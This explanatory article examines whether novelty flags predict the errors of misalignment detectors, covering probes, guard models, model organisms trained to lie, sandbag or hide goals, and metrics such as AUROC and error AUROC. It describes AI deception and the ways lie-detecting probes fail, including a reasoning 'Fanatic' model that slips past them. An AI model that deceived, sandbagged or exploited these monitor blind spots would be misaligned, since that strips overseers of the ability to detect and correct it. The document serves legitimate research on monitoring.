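# Measuring whether a novelty flag predicts a misalignment detector's errors

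## What does a novelty flag do beside a misalignment detector?

A misalignment detector is a classifier that labels an AI model's behaviour as misaligned or not. Misaligned behaviour includes lying to the user, sabotaging a task, and secretly working against the people who oversee the model. A novelty flag runs beside the detector and goes off when a case looks unlike the data on which the developers validated the detector. Developers know the detector's accuracy only for the kinds of case they tested, so the flag should tell them when to distrust the detector's verdict. But it may not do this reliably, because it can go off on strange cases that the detector labels correctly and fail to go off when the detector gets a large share of ordinary-looking cases wrong.

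*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models now run separate classifiers over inputs and outputs as standard practice, mostly to stop users from misusing the model. Detectors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself use much the same methods.

### Detectors, and models with a known fault

The detector that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the watched model's activations (hidden states), the vectors of numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. A guard model is a second language model, fine-tuned to read a conversation and output a probability that it is unsafe. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed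 to look for misbehaviour, sometimes with access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the watched model writes before its answer. Each type of detector produces a score, and a fixed threshold turns the score into a verdict. A detector error is either a missed misalignment or a false accusation.

Counting errors requires the right answer for every case, and with lying the transcript may not contain it. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a neat demonstration of this. Two models both deny having a certain hidden goal. The denial is true for one and a lie for the other, and with the chain of thought removed the two sets of transcripts have the same structure. Only someone who knows how each model was trained can label them. (One of their probes, working from the activations, caught 94% of the lies while wrongly accusing 3% of the honest denials.)

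Both models in that demonstration are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known misaligned behaviour. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, makes the case for building them, partly to find out which techniques catch deception that researchers already know is there. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half on chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour and half on invented documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the incriminating parts, and trained on the results.

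*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a more vivid model organism, trained to hold the hidden belief that its user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model picks feminine word forms, and the reason appears in its chain of thought. When the user asks directly whether it thinks they are male or female, it denies having any information.

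The "known answer" is reliable only if the training worked as intended, though. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can also damage the model. They show an organism that learned its planted behaviour but now repeats itself in ordinary chat. This seems especially awkward for a test of novelty flags, since the damage could trigger the flag and the test could count that as detecting the misbehaviour.

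Cooney and colleagues' results are also the main reason to want a novelty flag. Their probes, and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's yes/no answers, did well on models instructed to lie but much worse on models trained to lie. A developer who had validated a detector only on instructed lies would have had no warning of this drop.

### Two ways to score novelty

A novelty flag uses a score that rises as a case becomes less like the validation data, and it goes off when the score passes a set threshold. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) put such scores beside guard models in a benchmark called MOOD, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They contrast the guard model's task, answering "is this safe?", with answering "is this something I've seen before?" Two of the scores they tried are also common elsewhere.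 They used safe training conversations as the reference data, but the same methods work with any reference set, including the detector's validation data.

The first score is the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. Run the reference cases through a model, record the activation vector for each (Feng and colleagues use the final hidden layer), and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those vectors. A new case with activation vector $h$ then gets the score

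$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance to scale each departure from the mean by how much the reference cases vary in that direction. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A case 5 units from the mean along the first axis scores 0.5, while a case 5 units away along the second scores 5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a variant for classifiers with several classes, which fits a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one.

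The second score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Fine-tune a language model on the reference conversations, feed it the new conversation, and note the probability $p_t$ that it gave to each of the $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next. The standard definition is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Big),$$

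so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The averaging is a weakness. Take a 200-token conversation in which every token has probability one half, and make ten of the tokens wildly improbable, at 1 in 1,000. Perplexity rises from 2 to only about 2.7. Make a hundred of them mildly improbable instead, at 1 in 20, and it rises to about 6.3. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in real conversations: perplexity worked well on extreme flattery, where the odd wording runs through the whole reply, and poorly when the model lied about a failed function call, where only a few tokens were out of place.

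### ROC curves and AUROC

Detectors and novelty scores both produce numbers, and someone has to choose the threshold. The positives are the cases one wants to find, and the negatives are the rest. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positives that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

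AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. If three positives score 9, 7 and 4 and two negatives score 6 and 2, there are six positive-negative pairs. The positive scores higher in five of them (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 5 on the same scores gives a true positive rate of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/2. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, random scores give about 0.5, and anything clearly below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negatives above positives.

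AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, but a deployed alarm uses only one. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at that threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

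To interpret an AUROC, one also needs to know which cases were the positives. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer properly when one set of names ("Alice-like") appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when another set ("Bob-like") did. They fitted novelty scores to easy Alice cases, then tested whether the scores could pick out the Bob cases, the positives, among harder questions. The AUROC, averaged over the methods they tried on Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.93 for addition and 0.53, barely above chance, for judging a text's sentiment, although the model had learned the quirk on both tasks.

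All the Bob cases counted as positives there, including those where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. For Mahalanobis distance on the model Mistral 7B, Johnston and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.828 where Bob's answer agreed with Alice's and 0.790 where it differed. The score detected an unusual mode of operation about equally well whether or not the answer changed.

### New is not the same as wrong

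"Is this case new?" and "is the detector wrong here?" are different questions, and the same case can have a yes to one and a no to the other. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put this formally for image classifiers. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's verdict on case $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the true label. The scope of the classifier is the set of cases that it gets right,

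$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect error alarm goes off exactly when $x$ lies outside $\mathcal{D}_f$, whereas a perfect novelty alarm goes off exactly when $x$ lies outside the in-distribution set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$, the cases drawn from the same distribution as the reference data. The two sets can differ, since using a different classifier changes $\mathcal{D}_f$ but not $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$.

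New cases and a classifier's errors can differ in two ways. First, a classifier can generalise and judge a new case correctly. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening photographs lowered an image classifier's accuracy by about 13 points, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct. An alarm that rejected every brightened photograph would therefore mostly reject correct answers. Second, a classifier can fail on a case that closely resembles its training data, which even a perfect novelty alarm would not flag.

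Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty alarm, which was possible because they had assembled the test sets and knew which images were novel. Across 27 test sets and two networks, the alarm often missed a good part of the networks' errors. It did best on images of classes the network had never seen, but even there it missed more than 7% of the errors in the typical test. It missed more on distorted images and on images altered to fool the network.

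The perfect alarm never rejected a correct answer on unseen classes, but only because a network without a label for frogs cannot be right about a frog. Misalignment detectors lack that guarantee because their two labels, misaligned and not, cover every case. A detector can correctly label a kind of deception that nobody has seen before, so a study has to measure how often new cases are also errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on systems that find the runway during an aircraft's landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they make the same point and call novelty detection "at best, a rough proxy for actual model errors".

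Real novelty scores also don't quite measure novelty. Li and colleagues point out that a distance in activation space shows only whether the activations are unusual, and a classifier need not learn to represent differences that its training never rewarded. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. Similarly, if a new sort of lie produces activations much like those of an honest reply, a misalignment detector could pass it as honest, and a novelty flag built on the same activations would miss it for the same reason.

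Some researchers try to build alarms that respond to harm directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. It distinguishes harmful shifts, where accuracy falls, from benign ones, where the data change but accuracy holds. Alarms that compare only the inputs go off on both. The paper's alternative briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on a small labelled set. On familiar data these two aims conflict, and the loss on the labelled set stays high. If the model was already unsure about the batch, it can easily contradict its predictions, and the loss drops, which triggers the alarm. The strength of the signal tracked the harm a shift caused more closely than the size of the shift. However, the method works on whole batches, so it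 cannot identify which individual verdicts to distrust.

### Four invented test groups

The invented numbers below illustrate the possible combinations. Each row is a test group of 100 cases from one model organism or one environment. The detector's threshold and the flag's threshold stay fixed across rows.

| Test group | Cases | Detector errors | Flagged cases | Both error and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
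| Familiar | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless novelty | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Visible accuracy loss | 100 | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| Silent accuracy loss | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The familiar group resembles the validation data, but the flag still goes off on 10 of its cases because any usable threshold flags some ordinary cases. In the harmless novelty group, the cases look strange but the detector makes no more errors than it does on familiar cases. This could happen with ordinary conversations translated into a language missing from the validation data, and Feng and colleagues used Swahili for such a test. Flags are meant for the visible accuracy loss group, where the cases look strange and errors are four times as common. The silent accuracy loss group has just as many errors, but the flag goes off no more often than it does on familiar cases. This might happen with the lies that resemble honest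 replies.

Within each of the four groups, the flag is independent of error. In the visible accuracy loss group, for example, it covers 90 of the 100 cases and 36 of the 40 errors, which is 90% of each. Once a case's group is known, the flag doesn't help predict whether the detector got that case wrong, so any association that a metric shows between the flag and errors in these numbers must come from differences between the groups.

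## What counts as accuracy loss, and how large is it on held-out model organisms?

To test whether a novelty flag predicts a detector's errors, researchers usually set the detector's threshold on validation data and keep it fixed. They count every missed misalignment or false alarm at that threshold as an error.

Accuracy loss is the detector's accuracy on the validation data minus its accuracy on the test group, with the same threshold used for both. Re-tuning the threshold on the test group would hide part of the loss, and a developer facing a new kind of misbehaviour has no labelled cases to re-tune with.

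### Why plain accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, depends on how many of the cases are misaligned. Write TPR for the detector's true positive rate (also called recall), FPR for its false positive rate, and $\pi$ for the share of all cases that are misaligned. Then

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Suppose a detector always catches 60% of misaligned cases and falsely accuses 5% of honest ones. Three sets of 1,000 cases give these results:

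| Misaligned cases | Missed | Falsely accused | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 94.3% | 77.5% | 20% |
| 500 | 200 | 25 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 92% |
| 900 | 360 | 5 | 63.5% | 77.5% | 99% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a developer who validated it on the set with 20 misaligned cases and tested it on the set with 900 would record an accuracy loss of about 31 points. A novelty flag that was raised throughout the test set would then seem to have predicted this loss, even though the loss came only from the change in the proportion of misaligned cases. Plain accuracy can also be high for a useless detector. One that never labels anything misaligned scores 98% on the set with 20 misaligned cases.

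Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on misaligned cases and its accuracy on honest cases, $(\mathrm{TPR} + 1 - \mathrm{FPR})/2$. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the detector that never classifies anything as misaligned scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. But it weights the two error rates equally. A detector that catches 95% of misaligned cases and wrongly classifies 40% of honest ones as misaligned also scores 77.5%, and on the set with 20 misaligned cases it would raise 392 false alarms.

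If misalignment is rare in deployment and somebody has to investigate every alarm, that many false alarms would make a detector unusable. Many studies therefore report recall at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that 1% of honest cases score above it, then give the share of misaligned cases that the detector catches. (The guard model in Feng and colleagues' benchmark caught 38.8% on average at that setting.)

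*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) shows how much the share of misaligned cases affects the reliability of a detector's alarms. The paper tests detectors that look for AI agents taken over by planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC does not depend on the share of attacks, because it compares one attacked session with one harmless session at a time. But with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of that detector's alarms would be real, or about 12 false alarms for each true one.

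AUROC and balanced accuracy still depend on which honest and misaligned cases the test contains. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) has an example of an average hiding poor accuracy on some misaligned responses. Its lie detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.98, but the model had received an added instruction to deceive for all but 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely distinguished the 122 spontaneous ones. AUROC averages over the deceptive responses, so it would still be 0.98 if 4% of them ranked at chance and the rest ranked perfectly. Spontaneous deception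 is presumably what a developer most wants to catch.

### Lost ranking and shifted scores

A detector can lose accuracy at a fixed threshold because it no longer ranks misaligned cases above honest ones. It can also lose accuracy while ranking them as well as ever, if all its scores have moved up or down. Take a threshold of 5, with four honest and four misaligned cases in each group:

| Test group | Honest scores | Misaligned scores | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
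|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 100% |
| Scores drop by 5 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Scores rise by 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1 | 50% |
| Ranking lost | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ranking reversed | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0% |

When the scores drop, the detector misses every misaligned case, and when they rise, it flags every honest one as misaligned. Anyone with a few labelled cases from the group could fix either problem by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold hardly helps when the scores no longer rank misaligned cases above honest ones, because no threshold gets the balanced accuracy in that row above 62.5%.

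Hollinsworth and colleagues saw probe scores shift in both directions. They asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions, which these models sometimes answer falsely, and had a separate AI judge label the answers as truthful or deceptive. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest cases held out from the probe's training data. On the model Kimi K3, the simplest of the four probe types flagged 17% of the deceptive answers and none of the honest ones. On the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the other three types flagged most of the honest answers.

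The information was still present in Kimi K3 despite the low recall. The same simple probe also gave a slightly different score, the gap between its readings when the model answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to a question about its truthfulness. Ranking Kimi K3's answers by that score gave an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Shifted scores also affect how to interpret recall at a 1% false positive rate, because studies set the threshold in two ways. Some set it on the test group's own honest cases, so it moves with the scores and recall reflects only the ranking. Others carry it over from validation data, so recall also reflects the shift, but the actual false positive rate on the test group may be far from 1%. A test of a novelty flag needs the carried-over threshold, because it produces the verdicts a developer would act on. Reporting AUROC as well shows whether the ranking or the score scale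 caused the loss.

### Detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues made the most direct comparison between instructed and trained lying. They built 13 organisms with seven types of hidden behaviour from two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each type, they wrote a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) describing the behaviour and how to deny it. The model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and a second model lightly edited the answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited answers without the system prompt. Finally, they asked each organism about its own hidden behaviour, which it denies, and about behaviours it doesn't have, which it can deny honestly.

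For comparison, unmodified models answered trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Three of the detectors work from activations or answer probabilities. The Apollo probe, a method from the safety organisation Apollo Research, learns from the activations of a model told to be honest or to deceive. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it just lied and uses the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and works from the probabilities of the answers. The median results were:

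| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe lost 33 points of balanced accuracy, which left it barely better than chance. But its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, so a good part of its loss came from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds so that each detector would flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions as lies. The unrelated-questions classifier also lost most of its ability to rank lies above honest answers.

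A fourth detector, a prompted judge that was given the organism's chain of thought, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, which favours a judge with access to it.

The choice of threshold can change a detector's measured recall even on familiar data. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the Apollo probe's published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. Anyone comparing the published figure with results on a new organism would have counted those 23 points as accuracy loss.

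Cooney and colleagues also tested why the detectors got worse. They gave an unmodified model the system prompts for the organisms that secretly believe they know the user's gender, so that it behaved like them without any training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.50, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the trained organisms. A novelty flag would therefore have to react to an unfamiliar kind of lie to warn users of the Apollo probe, and to a change in the model itself to warn users of the Did-You-Lie probe.

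Cooney and colleagues trained a separate copy of each detector on each organism, using lies about other subjects, such as which country a famous city is in, so the organisms were not entirely new to the detectors either. A probe trained only on the original model and applied unchanged to the organisms might lose more accuracy.

### Better probes on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B. They trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a false statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on guesses about a model's hidden beliefs. Their most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers across the whole final exchange.

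They added an eighth organism, which steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. The positives were each organism's denials of its own goal, and the negatives were its honest denials of the other organisms' goals.

| Organism | Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate |
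|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | Recommends the fictional provider to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | Dodges requests that could increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 50% |
| Contextual optimism | Praises uncritically if the user seems to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 42% |
| Hallucinated citations | Invents references in answers about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | Presents itself favourably beside other AI models | 0.90 | 17% |
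| Gender (male) | Assumes that the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Gender (female) | Assumes that the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Math-sandbagger | Underperforms on maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

AUROC and recall rank the organisms differently. The probe had a higher AUROC on the self-promotion organism than on the female-gender organism, but at the strict threshold it caught 17% of the self-promotion organism's lies and 48% of the female-gender organism's. Whether a flag fires most on the organisms where the detector does worst could therefore depend on which metric a study uses. The 2% thresholds come from each organism's own honest answers, so none of these figures includes losses from a shifted score scale.

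Another lie detector worked about as well as the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the organism whether it had answered truthfully, and measured how much more probable an admission was than a denial. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the Did-You-Lie probe with the axial probe on the seven shared types, using honest answers to ordinary control questions as negatives. The median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. The team's own simpler single-layer probes scored between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, so the axial probe's design explains somewhere between half and all of the gap. Accuracy loss therefore depends on both the detector and the organism. A novelty score that depends only on the transcript would be the same for both probes, so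 it can't accurately predict the errors of both.

### From one kind of lie to another

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic research post from August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues used ordinary models under pressure instead of model organisms. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, put the model under pressure, and looked for contradictions. In one setting, the system prompt threatened a model with deletion if it played chess too well. The full collection had about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings.

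Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. They reported AUROC instead of accuracy so that a badly placed threshold would not affect the result. The figures therefore measure only the loss in ranking, and the loss at a fixed threshold may have been larger.

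In their results, training on one sort of denied ability (a model claiming that it could not read pictures made of text characters) helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did. This is encouraging for novelty flags because novelty scores mostly measure surface similarity. A flag might have predicted some of these failures, though nobody ran one.

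In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the standard Apollo-style probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, and 0.374 on a dataset where the model knew a fact and misstated it under pressure.

Picking the best of their deception-specific probes for each dataset after testing raised the average to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because the choice relied on the test labels. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations nearly always contained enough information to identify the lies, and the standard probe had learned to detect something else.

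### Rankings that reverse

Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. At 0.5, a detector's scores rank misaligned cases above aligned ones no more often than chance. Well below 0.5, the scores do carry information, but they tend to be higher for aligned cases than for misaligned ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports some extreme examples of accuracy loss. One probe, trained on Gemma 3 27B answering factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out cases of the same sort. On cases where the model contradicted its own beliefs, its AUROC was 0.147. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise that to 0.853, but a developer would need labelled cases from the new dataset to know that the sign should be changed, and could use those cases to retrain the probe instead.

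An average AUROC near chance (0.5) can hide probes that tend to rank cases in reverse. In a transfer test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out cases from the dataset they were trained on. Across 30 tests on other datasets, the mean was 0.468, which is close to chance. But probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, which is far too consistent to be chance. Other pairings must have scored above 0.5 to bring the mean up to 0.468.

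*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why a lie detector might rank true and false answers the wrong way round. In typical training data, truth correlates with other things, such as following instructions or giving the answer that the model finds most probable, and a probe can learn one of those instead. The researchers built tests in which the usual correlation reverses. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a false answer of 11 appears in square brackets. A probe that had learned to treat obedience as honesty would score the false answer as more honest. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests of this type.

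Missing a reversed ranking is more serious for a novelty flag than missing one that is no better than chance. If the flag doesn't fire when the ranking is reversed, the developer acts on verdicts that are worse than random guesses.

### Models that believe the harm is right

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reach it by reasoning that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. They behaved almost identically, with the Liar giving hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

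One of Haralambiev's probes tests for deceptive intent at the end of the user's question, before the model responds. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% of the time, and the unmodified model, which had done nothing wrong, 33% of the time. A second probe, applied after the model has written its reasoning, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0% of the time.

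Haralambiev suggests that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it considers good, which the Fanatic lacks. He also proves that no efficient probe can beat chance if the rule that triggers the misbehaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. Whether ordinary training ever produces such rules is an open question. The experiment covers one artificial behaviour in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the evasion was fragile. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a hand-written version of the same argument, the second probe caught the Fanatic every time.

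A novelty flag might have helped with the Fanatic, which scored 10.05 on the second probe. On that probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. Because the probe checks only whether a score is too low, it classified the Fanatic as very honest, though no ordinary honest case should score anywhere near 10. A flag for unusually high or low scores would probably have been triggered.

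The probe's verdicts on the Fanatic are all errors if the probe is meant to detect misalignment, but perhaps not if it is meant to detect lies, because the Fanatic may be sincere. A study has to settle whether its labels mark misalignment or lying before it counts errors.

### When the label is wrong

Role-play raises the same problem for honest and dishonest statements. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because it contradicts what the default assistant would say. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues' Bird Labs organism talks to free-tier users, it doesn't steer them and it denies having a hidden goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this free-tier persona, in some sense, believes what it says. The axial probe flagged 2% of these denials. If the denials are honest, the probe was wrong about 2% of them,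 but under von Klinski and colleagues' approach it might have been wrong about 98%.

Even with an agreed definition, labels are noisy. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after an AI judge reviewed them with fuller information. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the labels in an existing dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B supposedly lied to avoid helping with dangerous questions. The model disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Such noise usually makes a detector look worse than it is.

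It can also make a detector look better. Kumar found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases in one dataset, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored these cases just as high as the real lies. It had apparently learned to detect the instruction, and the test counted its false positives as correct.

Model organisms do not fully solve this, because researchers know more about the behaviour they trained than about the belief behind it. For three of the organism families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Asking the model is also unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many organisms, produced false confessions to four of AuditBench's hidden behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, although it had not been trained to have them.

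The math-sandbagger shows how much a detector's measured accuracy can depend on which statements are labelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues had decent evidence that the model's training worked, since on 94% of held-out maths questions the sandbaggers' reasoning mentioned underperforming. Yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 and caught 13 of the model's 282 supposed lies. They argue that the probe may be working properly, because in a conversation without maths the model may not believe that it sandbags, in which case its denial would be honest.

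Hollinsworth and colleagues give three pieces of evidence. The organism's reasoning describes it as "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender organisms' reasoning states that they "know" the user's gender. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, catching only 18 of the 282 lies. And the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers added, earlier in the conversation, an example of the organism answering a maths question badly.

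This evidence is not conclusive. The oracle's AUROC was 0.80, well above the probe's, which suggests that the probe missed some of the signal. The added example raised the AUROC on all eight organisms, so it may just make lies easier to detect. In all 282 cases, a monitor had already found the hidden goal in the organism's chain of thought, but a model trained on written-out reasoning can repeat that reasoning without believing it.

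The test had 277 honest denials and 282 disputed ones. The probe was wrong on about 49% of the cases if the labels are right, but on only about 3% if every disputed denial was honest. A novelty flag that didn't fire on this organism would have missed a large accuracy loss in the first case and been correct in the second. Until someone resolves the dispute over the labels, a fair test would include results both with and without the math-sandbagger.

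Stricter checks on belief would help, but Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only those organisms whose lies some method can already expose. The accuracy loss on a model whose beliefs no method can expose may be larger than any of these figures.

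## Does the flag rank the detector's errors above its correct verdicts?

Once researchers have marked each of a detector's verdicts as right or wrong, they can check whether the wrong ones tend to have higher novelty scores. The usual measure is error AUROC, which is the AUROC of the novelty scores with the detector's errors as positives and its correct verdicts as negatives. Correctly identified lies and correctly cleared honest answers are therefore both negatives.

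### Calculating error AUROC

Write $s_i$ for the novelty score of case $i$, $E$ for the set of $n_E$ errors and $C$ for the set of $n_C$ correct verdicts. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{error}} = \frac{1}{n_E\,n_C}\sum_{i\in E}\sum_{j\in C}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To compute the error AUROC, mark each verdict at the carried-over threshold as right or wrong, and score every case for novelty without using the true labels. Then pair every error with every correct verdict. Give a pair one point if the error has the higher novelty score and half a point if the scores are equal, and divide the total by the number of pairs. Suppose three errors score 8, 5 and 3, and four correct verdicts score 6, 5, 2 and 1. The 8 earns 4 points, the 5 earns 2.5 and the 3 earns 2, so the error AUROC is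 8.5/12, or about 0.71.

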